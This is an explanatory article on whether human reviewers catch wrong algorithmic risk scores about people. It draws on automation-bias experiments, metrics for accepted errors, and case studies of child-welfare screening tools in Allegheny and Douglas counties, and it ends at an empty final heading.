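# When human reviewers accept wrong AI risk scores about people

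## Risk scores, human review and how accepted errors are counted

A risk score is a number or grade that software assigns to a person to express how likely it is that, for example, a prisoner will reoffend or a benefit claimant is committing fraud. Courts, police forces, welfare offices, hospitals and employers all use such scores. Usually a human reviewer sees the score and makes the final decision. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that laws and policy recommendations present human involvement as a safeguard against wrong or biased output, but that research has not settled whether the safeguard works.

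Human review works to the extent that reviewers reject wrong scores and keep right ones. This is hard to measure because "wrong" has several meanings here, and because the most readily available figure, how often staff agree with the software, does not show whether the scores they accepted were right.

### From data to decision

Nora Lind, an invented claimant, gets housing benefit from her city. The welfare office has records of her address, household members, declared earnings and past claims. A company has fitted a statistical model to several thousand old cases in which investigators either found fraud or did not. From Nora's records, the model estimates a 22% probability that investigators would find fraud in her case. The office prefers a simpler scale, so the software ranks her against all other claimants and displays a score of 93 out of 100, meaning that about 93% of claimants have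 a lower probability than she does.

The office wants to investigate everyone who scores 90 or above. That threshold is a policy choice, quite possibly based on staffing, since the office has enough investigators for a tenth of its claimants. Nora's score of 93 is above the threshold, so the software raises a flag, an alert that marks her for action. A caseworker receives the flag with her score, her file and perhaps a brief explanation of why she scored high. The caseworker can open an investigation, as the flag recommends, or override the flag by deciding against the recommendation. If the caseworker opens an investigation, the office stops Nora's payments until it ends.

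The caseworker sees a score of 93 and a flag, but may never learn that the model estimates nearly four in five people with records like Nora's have done nothing wrong. Officials in Catalonia use software called RisCanvi to rate the risk that prison inmates will reoffend. Only 18% of the inmates with a high-risk rating went on to reoffend, and Agudo and colleagues point out that these officials also do not see that figure when they use the system.

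### Three senses of a wrong score

The software may have miscalculated. Suppose a faulty database query returns zero for months in which Nora did declare earnings, and with the right inputs she would have scored 58 instead of 93. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a similar fault that caused hotline screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to see miscalculated child-welfare scores. Anyone with the correct data can detect such an error by running the model again. That doesn't establish whether Nora committed fraud, because an honest person can correctly score 93 and someone who did commit fraud can get that score by mistake.

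A flag can also be wrong because it states a false fact. For example, the office treats Nora as a fraud case when there was no fraud, or a face-recognition system identifies a man as the robber on a video when the robber was someone else. The 22% probability can still be correct if Nora is honest, because it allowed for that possibility, but the flag is wrong. In both cases the truth already exists when the reviewer sees the flag, so checking bank statements or an alibi could reveal the error.

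Forecasts are different because one person's outcome usually can't show whether the score was wrong. If Nora's score had given her a 70% chance of falling behind with her rent in the coming year, and she then paid every month, the forecast could still have been a good one. Of every 100 people who get a good 70% forecast, 30 will pay on time, and Nora may be one of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the general point that predictions about what people will do carry some uncertainty that no method can remove, so any forecaster, human or machine, will sometimes miss. The proper test is to count how many of all the people with a 70% forecast fell behind. If only 40 in 100 did, the scores ran too high, though that would not show that Nora's own score was wrong.

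Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. If the office sees a 70% risk that Nora won't pay and arranges a payment plan, and Nora then pays, the plan may be the reason she paid. A researcher who counts every failed forecast as an error that the reviewer should have caught will count too many errors.

Overriding a correct score is not always a mistake, either. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that in child welfare the risk the software estimates is one consideration among several, and a screener may rightly decline to open an investigation because another has just finished. Whether the score was right is a separate question from whether the decision was right, and studies that combine the two do so for convenience.

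### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists began measuring how people handle wrong computer advice in aircraft cockpits. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and others simulated airline-style cockpits in the laboratory, with automation that gave pilots chances to make errors. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for the errors pilots make when they rely on the computer's cue instead of seeking out and weighing information. The term now has a similar meaning, which is following an automated output despite available evidence against it.

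Accepting wrong risk scores leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong flag or a score that is too high, such as when a caseworker investigates an honest claimant whose file would have cleared her. An omission error is failing to act because the software gave no flag or a score that was too low. In a welfare office, omission errors are harder to find because nobody had a reason to open the files.

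Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999 and detailed in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They steered with a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

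The aid gave no alert for six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) among students who had only the instruments. On six other occasions, the aid gave a directive that conflicted with the instruments, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six (65%). Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six false directives, and only one followed none.

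The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its directives were correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Over the whole session, they gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.68 without it. The aid therefore improved overall performance but also caused a new kind of mistake, and reporting either result alone would be misleading.

Only the figure for missed events has a comparison group. The error rate was 3% without the aid and 41% with it, so one can attribute the difference of 38 percentage points to the aid. The 65% has no such baseline, because students without the aid received no directives to obey. A baseline is easier to get for risk scores, since a caseworker who saw no score might still have decided to investigate Nora.

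Professional pilots did no better in a related trial. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire that they could check. The same pilots later answered on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, which is a good reason to distrust surveys on the subject. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance by what people do and distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude. People may follow a system they don't much trust because it saves them time.

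Skitka also tested remedies on 144 students who flew a simulator alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to each directive or telling students they must check. Students who had a lesson about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of six false directives, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but the lesson did not reduce omission errors. These results suggest that a second signature or an on-screen reminder may not fix a review stage, although students in a simulator work under very different conditions from staff in a welfare office.

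Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two kinds of automation bias in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*. In weak automation bias, the person never consults evidence that is within easy reach. In strong automation bias, the person knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. The students who obeyed a false directive may have failed to look at the gauge, or they may have looked and obeyed anyway. The button press looks the same in both cases, but a remedy for one may be useless against the other. If the caseworker cannot see why the software flagged Nora and her file holds nothing relevant, the contrary evidence is out of reach, so accepting the flag is not automation bias, even though the wrong flag still gets through.

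Evidence is therefore one condition to examine in any case of accepted error, and the literature suggests others. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, lists influences on automation bias that include AI literacy (what a reviewer knows about how AI systems work and fail), professional expertise and the effort that checking takes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort.

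People can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting a score that it would have been better to follow. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even when they had also watched it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

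De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task helps explain why some studies find automation bias and others find algorithm aversion. Research on automation bias has mostly used diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as whether an engine is on fire. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly used forecasts, where even the best method makes repeated, visible errors. Risk scores about people include both kinds of task. A fraud flag is a diagnosis and a reoffending score is a forecast, so there is no reason to expect reviewers to treat them alike.

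### What an agreement rate hides

Suppose the city's software raises 1,000 flags, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong, and the caseworkers accept 950. Their agreement rate, the share of all scores that reviewers follow, is 95%. Caseworkers who approve flags with little scrutiny could produce that rate, but so could careful ones who object only when they have grounds. Telling the two apart requires knowing how many of the 50 overridden flags were wrong.

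| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags accepted, of 800 | 800 | 760 |
| Wrong flags accepted, of 200 | 150 | 190 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong-score acceptance rate | 75% | 95% |
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 850 | 770 |

In Office A, all 50 overrides were of wrong flags. The wrong-score acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong scores that reviewers follow, is 150 out of 200, or 75%. In Office B, the caseworkers accept 95% of the right flags and 95% of the wrong ones, so they are no better than chance at telling them apart. The last row assumes that overriding a wrong flag is correct and overriding a right one is not. On that assumption, Office A gets more cases right than the 800 the software would have got alone, and Office B gets fewer, even though both offices have the same agreement rate.

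An office can use the agreement rate to work out the minimum number of wrong flags its caseworkers accepted, but only if it knows how many flags were wrong. With 200 wrong flags among the 1,000 and only 50 overrides, caseworkers must have accepted at least 150 wrong flags, even if every override was correct. If only 50 flags had been wrong, the same 95% agreement rate would have been compatible with perfect review. An office that does not know how often its software errs cannot tell which situation it is in.

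The wrong-score acceptance rate can be misleading on its own, because caseworkers who override every flag will have a rate of zero but also let every real fraud go.

The 75% figure for Office A includes mistakes that caseworkers might have made without the score. Suppose equally capable caseworkers study the same 200 honest claimants' files without seeing a score and decide to investigate 60 of them, perhaps because the files look odd. Subtracting those 60 mistakes from the 150 in Office A leaves 90, so the wrong flags account for 45 of the 75 percentage points. If the unaided caseworkers had also picked out 150 honest people, the software would have added nothing to the total, and the likelier explanation would be that the same misleading records cause errors by both caseworkers and the model. The same subtraction applies to correct flags, which may lead caseworkers to frauds they would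 otherwise have missed.

Researchers have been slow to separate these quantities. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. They excluded several others that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people changed their answers. Only 13 of the 22 reported over-reliance, which is the acceptance of wrong advice, as a separate figure.

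### Five research designs

To fill in the table above for a real office, a researcher needs to know which scores were wrong and what reviewers would have done without them. Ideally, the researcher would also study real reviewers handling real cases. No common study design easily provides all of this.

| Design | Which scores were wrong? | What would happen with no score? | Real reviewers and cases? |
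|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Known in advance | Known, given a control group | Seldom |
| Change of answer after advice | Known, if the errors are planted | Each person's first answer | Seldom |
| Accidental fault in a live system | Known after recalculation | At best a comparison with earlier years | Yes |
| Random assignment of scores | Needs a separate check | Known | Yes |
| Override log | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

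A planted error is a wrong score that researchers show on purpose, like the six false directives in the flight simulator. Researchers can randomly assign who sees a wrong score and who sees a right one, which makes cause and effect clear. But the experiments are less realistic than real casework. It would be wrong for an office to send its caseworkers false fraud flags about living claimants, so participants judge invented or old cases with little at stake. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, most or all participants were laypeople or paid online workers. Agudo and colleagues defend their use of lay participants by citing earlier work in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike. That may be true for guessing at guilt from witness statements, but it is less convincing for a caseworker with a supervisor, a backlog and ten years of experience with fraud. It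 is also hard to choose how many errors to plant, because many errors make participants suspicious of everything and few leave little to count.

Many experimenters ask for an answer, then show the advice, then ask again. The simplest measure is the switch fraction. As *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it, this is the number of times people changed their answer to match the system, divided by the number of times they had disagreed with it at first. It has the same defect as the agreement rate, since a switch to a right answer and a switch to a wrong one count equally. A better measure looks only at cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong:

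relative self-reliance = (times the person kept the right answer) ÷ (times the person kept it + times the person gave it up for the wrong advice)

Suppose the caseworkers in Office A had first judged the 200 honest claimants unaided, clearing 140 and suspecting 60. After seeing the wrong flags, they keep 50 of the 140 correct judgments and abandon 90. Relative self-reliance is 50 ÷ 140, or about 36%. The subtraction also gave 90, but the researcher can now identify each abandoned judgment.

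Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice changes how they behave. Agudo and colleagues had participants judge defendants with wrong AI advice and found them less accurate when they saw the advice before making their own judgment than when they saw it after. Officials who use live systems typically see the score first and then confirm or modify it, so an experiment that collects first answers may overstate how accurate reviewers are in practice.

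Accidental software faults let researchers study how real staff respond to wrong scores about real people, which no ethics board would approve as an experiment. Researchers can recalculate the scores the software should have shown and compare decisions. But a fault may affect mainly people with a certain kind of record, and most of the scores may be off by only a point or two. The recalculated score is only what the model would have produced without the fault, and it may itself be a poor guide to the person. Outsiders also hear of a fault only if the organisation admits to it.

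With random assignment, the software calculates a score for every case and the office displays it for a random half. The half without displayed scores is the baseline, so the difference between the halves is the effect of showing scores in the real setting. If someone later establishes which scores were wrong in both halves, the result is exactly the subtraction of 60 from 150. Establishing this takes a lot of work, but without it the design measures only the average effect of right and wrong scores together. The office must also agree to hide scores that it presumably bought because it believed in them, and caseworkers who see scores on half their cases may apply what they learn to the rest.

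Override logs are large and easy to obtain, and most public figures come from them, including the 95% agreement of Spanish police with the scores that the VioGén system gives victims of domestic violence. A log records what reviewers did but not whether they were right, which often can never be established. If the caseworker overrides Nora's flag, for example, no investigator will ever find out whether she was honest. For RisCanvi, Agudo and colleagues set the 18% reoffending figure beside a log figure, that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. Together, the two figures are a reason to suspect weak review and to measure it with one of the other designs, but they don't show that officials accept ratings that are wrong four times in five. The 3.2% covers disagreement with the system in general, while the 18% covers high ratings only. Also, when an inmate with a high rating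 never reoffends, the forecast failed, but it may still have been a reasonable one.

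## Allegheny County: hotline screeners shown miscalculated scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Screeners answer the calls, gather information about each family, and recommend whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 they began to receive a risk score for each report from software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For at least the first year and a half, a fault made many of the scores wrong, and the screeners did not know. Researchers later compared the wrong scores with corrected ones to see how the screeners had responded.

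### How the tool worked and what went wrong

The first version of the tool had two statistical models. One estimated the probability that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the probability that the child would go into foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Both used county records about the family, including earlier child-welfare reports and records from criminal justice, behavioural health and public benefits. The software ranked the probabilities from each model and converted them to scores from 1 to 20, with 20 for the highest 5%. For a report about three siblings, it calculated six scores, and the screener saw only the highest.

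When a child's foster-care score reached 18, the screen also displayed the label "mandatory screen-in", and the county had to investigate unless a supervisor overrode the label. Supervisors who overrode it had to document their reasons (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). At any lower score, staff could disagree with the tool without giving a reason.

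The scores were wrong because the database queries that fetched a family's records sometimes returned zero when the true value was higher, including for past contact with child welfare. Missing history usually makes a family look less risky than it should, and Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that wrong scores were mostly too low. Screeners who had started the job before the launch saw an average score of 13.5 when the correct average was 14.6. Many scores were correct or nearly correct. The fault lasted until December 2017 according to Cheng and colleagues, but until February 2019 according to Cheng and Chouldechova.

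The recalculated scores also reflect some things nobody knew at the time of the call, because the county's information about the adults in a case, including who the alleged perpetrator is, can later change.

### Scores that were too low and scores that were too high

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. They excluded reports the county was legally required to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, because screeners had no choice in those cases. The county investigated about 45% of the remaining reports both before and after the tool's launch, probably because it lacked the staff to investigate more, but it chose different families. Among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The increase came in the month the tool launched, so the tool affected decisions.

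To find out whether screeners followed the tool blindly, the researchers compared families with similar displayed scores but different correct ones. Screeners relying only on the displayed score would have treated these families alike. But among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Those investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low went on to receive county services, compared with 15% of the others in the same band.

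Even among reports with the lowest displayed scores, the county investigated around 30%. Some families should have had the mandatory label but had a displayed foster-care score more than 12 points too low. The county was as likely to investigate these families as it was when the label appeared.

Families with scores that were too high did not benefit in the same way. In most bands, the county investigated them about as often as families for whom the same score was correct. It investigated them less often only in the highest band. The county investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The second figure is the wrong-score acceptance rate for the label.

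Cheng and Chouldechova found the same asymmetry in 14,475 reports, after controlling for the type of allegation, the people involved and the supervisor. At a given displayed score, the county was 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct, but only about 4 points less likely when the score was too high. Screeners therefore avoided many omission errors but relatively few commission errors.

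Part of the reason may be that screeners fear missing a child in danger more than they fear a needless investigation. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest this, and they also suggest that scores that are too high may be harder to spot. The fault makes the second explanation plausible. A query that wrongly returns zero lowers a score by leaving out something worrying, such as an earlier report of neglect, which a screener who opens the file will notice. The same error can raise a score only by leaving out something that counted in the family's favour, which is much easier to overlook. Most of the scores that were too high may also have been only slightly too high, leaving little to correct.

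### Mistaken labels and the supervisor

The difference between 57% and 66% is weak evidence that staff could recognise a mistaken label even when rejecting it required a supervisor. The 2022 reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues included only 41 reports with a mistaken label. A rate of 57% among 41 reports has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

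The 2020 figures compared mistaken labels with all labels, which doesn't show what would have happened to the same families without the mistake. The reanalysis estimated this with a regression, which compared cases while holding constant the correct score, the month, the screener and the type of allegation. A mistaken label multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4. Investigations of these families also seemed less likely to lead to services, as one would expect if some of them were unnecessary.

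With so few cases, neither result met the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set, and the researchers describe a slight tendency towards automation bias. Both analyses can be right, because the county may have investigated wrongly labelled families less often than rightly labelled ones, but still more often than it would have without the label.

When scores were too high but carried no mistaken label, the reanalysis found that the odds of an investigation were about 1.2 times those for families with the same correct score. The investigations led to services just as often, so the extra ones may have been justified.

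This is the only Allegheny evidence that points towards automation bias, and it concerns the only part of the tool that made disagreement harder. The added difficulty was probably modest. According to Cheng and colleagues, a supervisor made the final decision on every report anyway, so the label mainly added a default and some paperwork. Staff still rejected the label often, leaving about a third of the reports that carried it uninvestigated. If the 41 cases are a fair guide, even a modest obstacle to disagreement hurts the families the tool has wrongly labelled, because they need someone to disagree with it.

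### Detecting errors or giving the score little weight

These figures don't show that any screener looked at a 13 and realised it should have been an 18. Families whose scores were too low had more worrying files than their scores suggested, so a screener who never looked at the score and decided from the call and the file would still investigate them more often than other families with the same score. In the data, this would look the same as correcting the score.

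Decisions from before August 2016, when screeners saw no score, could settle the matter if researchers could work out the faulty score each family would have had. They could then check whether those decisions showed the same pattern. Neither the county nor the researchers have been able to reproduce the fault, so those scores are unknown.

The remaining evidence suggests that screeners gave the score some weight, but not much. Even before the launch, the share of reports that the county investigated rose closely with the score the tool would have given. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 before the launch and 0.98 after it. Screeners were already ranking families much as the model did before they had the tool, presumably because they read many of the same records.

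Cheng and Chouldechova estimate that, for two otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points. Going from the lowest score to the highest would add about 15 percentage points. In their figures for reports about Black and white children, the investigation rate rose by about 0.6 percentage points per point of displayed score while the fault lasted, and by about 1.9 after the county fixed it. Screeners may have come to rely on the tool more, especially as a new version had arrived by then. But the same change would occur if they had relied on their own judgment throughout and the scores had become accurate enough to match it.

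The effect of the mandatory label is harder to interpret. After the tool launched, the county investigated a larger share of the families who qualified for the label, at about the same rate whether or not it appeared. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most of these families still had fairly high displayed scores. They also suggest that the tool's arrival may have led screeners to pay more attention to family history in general, which would mean the tool changed how staff judged families even when its output was wrong.

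Some screeners had practical reasons to discount the score. In Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), outside evaluators recommended that the county increase buy-in among users, and several screeners complained that the software was slow and sometimes timed out. Scores seldom changed decisions in Colorado either, according to transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that Wildeman (2026) analysed in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

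A screener who relies on independent judgment protects a family from a wrong score just as well as a screener who detects the error. But a screener who gives scores little weight will not benefit from a correct score when their own judgment is wrong. The protection from independent judgment also lasts only as long as staff keep forming their own views.

### Why screeners did not simply follow the score

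De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that experience helped, because many screeners had learned the job without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool's launch and 300 after it, with 16 junior screeners who started later. The juniors followed displayed scores a little more closely, at 1.1 percentage points per score point compared with 0.8 for the seniors. But when a score without the mandatory label was too low, both groups raised their investigation rates by about the same amount, 15 percentage points for the juniors and 14 for the seniors. Experience without the tool does not seem to explain the corrections, although the juniors worked alongside colleagues who had that experience.

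Both groups had evidence that did not come from the score. Screeners could open the county databases, where the entries that the faulty queries had missed were still correct. They also had time to look. Cheng and Chouldechova put the average time from answering a call to finishing the write-up at 25 to 35 minutes. A screener who saw only the score, or a summary built from the same faulty queries, could not have discovered the missing history.

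Access to the records helps screeners when the software misreads a correct record, as it did here, but not when the record itself is wrong or misleading, because the screener and the model then rely on the same bad information. For example, screeners told Cheng and colleagues about separated parents who report each other out of spite. Each report goes into the database and may raise the family's score, and a screener who checks the file will find the same reports.

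The phone call gives screeners more independent information, because the tool does not use the allegation. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener handle a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool gave a low score and recommended against investigating. The screener thought the allegation was serious, found an earlier report of the same kind and decided to recommend an investigation.

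Every screener had both the records and the call, so researchers cannot say how much either contributed. The order of work may have mattered too. Cheng and colleagues describe screeners who wrote their recommendation before running the tool, the order that produced more accurate judgments in the experiment by Agudo and colleagues. But Cheng and Chouldechova describe screeners who received the score before making their recommendation.

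The tool also displayed no explanation of its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that listing the inputs might have exposed the fault, since a screener could have noticed an incorrect zero. They also suggest that screeners might have trusted the list and stopped opening the files, which would have made omission errors more likely.

### Racial gaps with and without staff

Cheng and colleagues used the corrected scores to estimate what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone. They assumed that the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. Under that rule, it would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff made the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

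Soon afterwards the county supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. De-Arteaga and colleagues made a similar comparison in their reanalysis. They used the scores that screeners actually saw and compared reports involving any Black child with all other reports.

| Share investigated, Black v. white or other (gap in points) | Tool alone | Staff with the tool | Staff before the tool |
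|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 71% v. 51% (20) | 62% v. 53% (9) | 53% v. 41% (11) |
| Stapleton and colleagues, better data | 68% v. 50% (18) | 50% v. 43% (7) | 51% v. 43% (8) |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues, displayed scores | 66% v. 51% (15) | 62% v. 53% (9) | 68% v. 59% (9) |

In all three analyses, the gap was smaller with staff involved than with the tool alone. But it was close to what it had been before the tool existed, especially in the two later analyses. The simplest explanation is that staff kept deciding much as they had before. The size of the tool's own gap also depends on the assumed threshold. Cheng and colleagues tried thresholds from 10 to 20, and the one they chose, 15, produced the second-largest gap. They had good reasons to choose it, because the tool's "high risk" band starts there and it keeps the total number of investigations close to the real one.

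Cheng and colleagues also interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021. Most of them thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services. For example, a family on welfare would have more public records than a similar family with private insurance and a private therapist. Black families in the county tend to have more such records, so staff who discount those records will narrow the racial gap, even if they aren't thinking about race. Some screeners did consider race, and said they made allowance for reporters who were quicker to report Black families.

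Cheng and Chouldechova found that the fault more often made scores too low for Black families and too high for white families. Among families with the same displayed score, the county investigated Black families more often, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the errors.

A smaller gap does not show that staff rejected the wrong scores and kept the right ones, because that depends on which decisions were correct, and the available measure of correctness is poor. It counts an investigation as correct if the child later went into foster care or someone reported the family again, but many staff think neither outcome is strong evidence of whether a child is safe. By this measure, Cheng and colleagues first found the tool alone more accurate than staff, at 51.0% to 46.5%. With the better data, Stapleton and colleagues found staff slightly more accurate, at 50.4%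 to 48.4%, and concluded that they could not tell from the comparison which was more accurate overall.

### The tool since 2018

The county still uses the tool. In December 2018 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services introduced a second version, which predicts only foster-care placement and no longer uses public-benefit records. The department's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, now describes the score less exactly, as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Staff who took this description literally would misjudge what a high score means, because a child can come to harm without entering foster care and can enter foster care for reasons other than abuse.

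The second version also made more use of defaults. According to the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a "high-risk protocol" now sets the default decision to "investigate". A new "low-risk protocol" sets it to "do not investigate" when the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can change either default and regularly do.

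After the change, the county investigated more children under the high-risk protocol. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2023) reports that the share of investigated children whose cases led to services fell by 8 percentage points. That could mean more unnecessary investigations. But the share also fell among children whose cases the county must investigate regardless of score, so other policy changes probably explain part of the drop.

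The low-risk protocol affects how staff can correct scores that are too low, the kind of error screeners had handled best. Under the first version, these scores carried no default, and staff could recommend an investigation if they thought a family needed one. If the queries failed in the same way today, some families with missing history would not be investigated unless a supervisor reversed the default.

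## Douglas County and a university admissions office: scores that rarely changed decisions

Martin Eiermann, Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which child-welfare staff in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports of abuse or neglect. They found only two reports where a risk score changed the decision. The transcripts recorded what staff said about the scores, whereas researchers studying Allegheny County, where screeners saw miscalculated scores, had to infer the scores' influence from the decisions. In an experiment at a selective American university, researchers also tested whether scores affected decisions, by randomly choosing which of two scores admissions officers saw.

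### A score that came after the first decision

Each morning in Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, two or three teams went through the previous day's reports and decided which families to investigate. Each team had at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, who had to reach a consensus. They looked up the family's history in child-welfare and court records, read the new report and discussed it. In the recorded meetings, they spent between one and 40 minutes on each report, and about 12 on average.

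The county's software used 460 items from child-welfare and public-benefit records to estimate how likely the county was to remove the child from home within two years. The team saw a score from 1 to 20. At the time, a score below 9 meant a less than 5% chance of removal, and a score of 20 meant a 35% chance. As in Allegheny County, the software did not use the new allegation.

Teams opened the score only after they had reached a preliminary decision. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, explain that the county had considered showing it first, which might have saved time and reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already thinks. The worry was that a team that saw a high score first would investigate without further thought. The county tried both orders over four weeks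 and chose to show the score last.

Showing the score last makes it harder for a team to follow a wrong score blindly. It also means the team has just agreed on an answer when it sees any score, right or wrong.

### How the teams responded

When the score matched the team's decision, staff noted the match and moved on to the next report. One caseworker said that if the score supports your decision, "you're good". Wildeman and colleagues found no case of anyone questioning a score that agreed with the team.

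A wrong score could easily go unnoticed this way. Suppose a team reads a report about a boy with bruises, accepts his parents' explanation and decides not to investigate. The software has missed part of the family's history and displays a 3 when the correct score is 18. The 3 fits the decision, so nobody looks further. The team had already made its mistake before seeing the score, but an 18 might have made someone reopen the discussion. A comparison with decisions made without any score would not count this as harm from the software, even though catching such cases was one reason to have it. Before the launch, Vaithianathan and colleagues had found that the county was not investigating a large proportion of the highest-scoring children.

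Scores in the middle of the range frustrated the teams, who had to decide yes or no. An 8 or a 12 didn't seem to support either answer. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called mid-range scores useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who were likely to leave home, so a team could have agreed to investigate above a certain percentage. But in the transcripts, staff discussed only the score from 1 to 20.

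Staff discussed surprising scores the most. They sometimes guessed a score before opening it, and when the guess was far off, they usually looked for a flaw in the software instead of reviewing their decision. One team declined to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the county had already looked into the earlier concerns. A boy whose report suggested neglect also scored 19. A caseworker argued that his score was too high because the report gave no sign of malnourishment and he had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces".

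Some of the reasons were good. The software had no data on the new allegation, so a child with no history could get a very low score however serious the injury. Other reasons were mistaken. One caseworker explained a low score by saying the family's only history was a drink-driving charge, but the software did not use parents' criminal records. A team that dismisses a surprising score for a mistaken reason could just as easily dismiss a correct score.

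All the staff had attended a three-hour training session. Vaithianathan and colleagues report that it dealt mostly with county policy but also covered how the model worked and how to obtain a score, and that trainers stressed that the score did not reflect the current allegation. But some staff said in the recorded meetings that they had not read the training materials, and some did not know which records the software used or what the score meant, though usually one person in the room could explain. More knowledge would have ruled out the drink-driving explanation, but it might also have given staff better arguments for ignoring the score.

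Both decisions that changed went from no investigation to further action. In the first, the team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After a score of 16 appeared, a caseworker urged the others to reconsider some cuts that might have come from scratching, because nobody could rule out abuse. In the second, the team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had another open report. A score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable with that, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open report and proposed a single investigation. In both cases, the score prompted staff to reconsider a doubt that was already in the file. The transcripts don't show whether the new decisions were better.

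The count of two changes in 207 reports understates the score's effect, because only some teams had access to the score. But the effect was much smaller than staff had expected. In mock meetings about three months before the launch, they had strongly agreed that the score helped them think more critically, and several times said they would have thought differently without it. The recordings come from the first months of use, and staff knew researchers were watching, which may have made them discuss cases more carefully than usual.

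### What the regression can and cannot show

Wildeman and colleagues also tested whether the teams investigated high-scoring families more often. They used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of an investigation changed with each extra point of score. The coefficient was -0.02, with a standard error of 0.04 and a p-value of 0.72. The estimated odds fell by about 2% per point, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

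However, the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about -0.10 to +0.06 per point. At +0.06, the odds of an investigation would be roughly three times as high for a family with a score of 20 as for a family with a score of 1. The data can't exclude an association that large.

The regression alone does not show how the same team would have decided without a score, although the researchers treat the result as confirmation that scores did not lead staff to reconsider. A team's decisions might be unrelated to the score even before anyone opens it, because the team cares most about the new allegation and the score is based on history. Researchers would need a comparison group to tell whether seeing the score changed decisions.

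### Trials with and without a score

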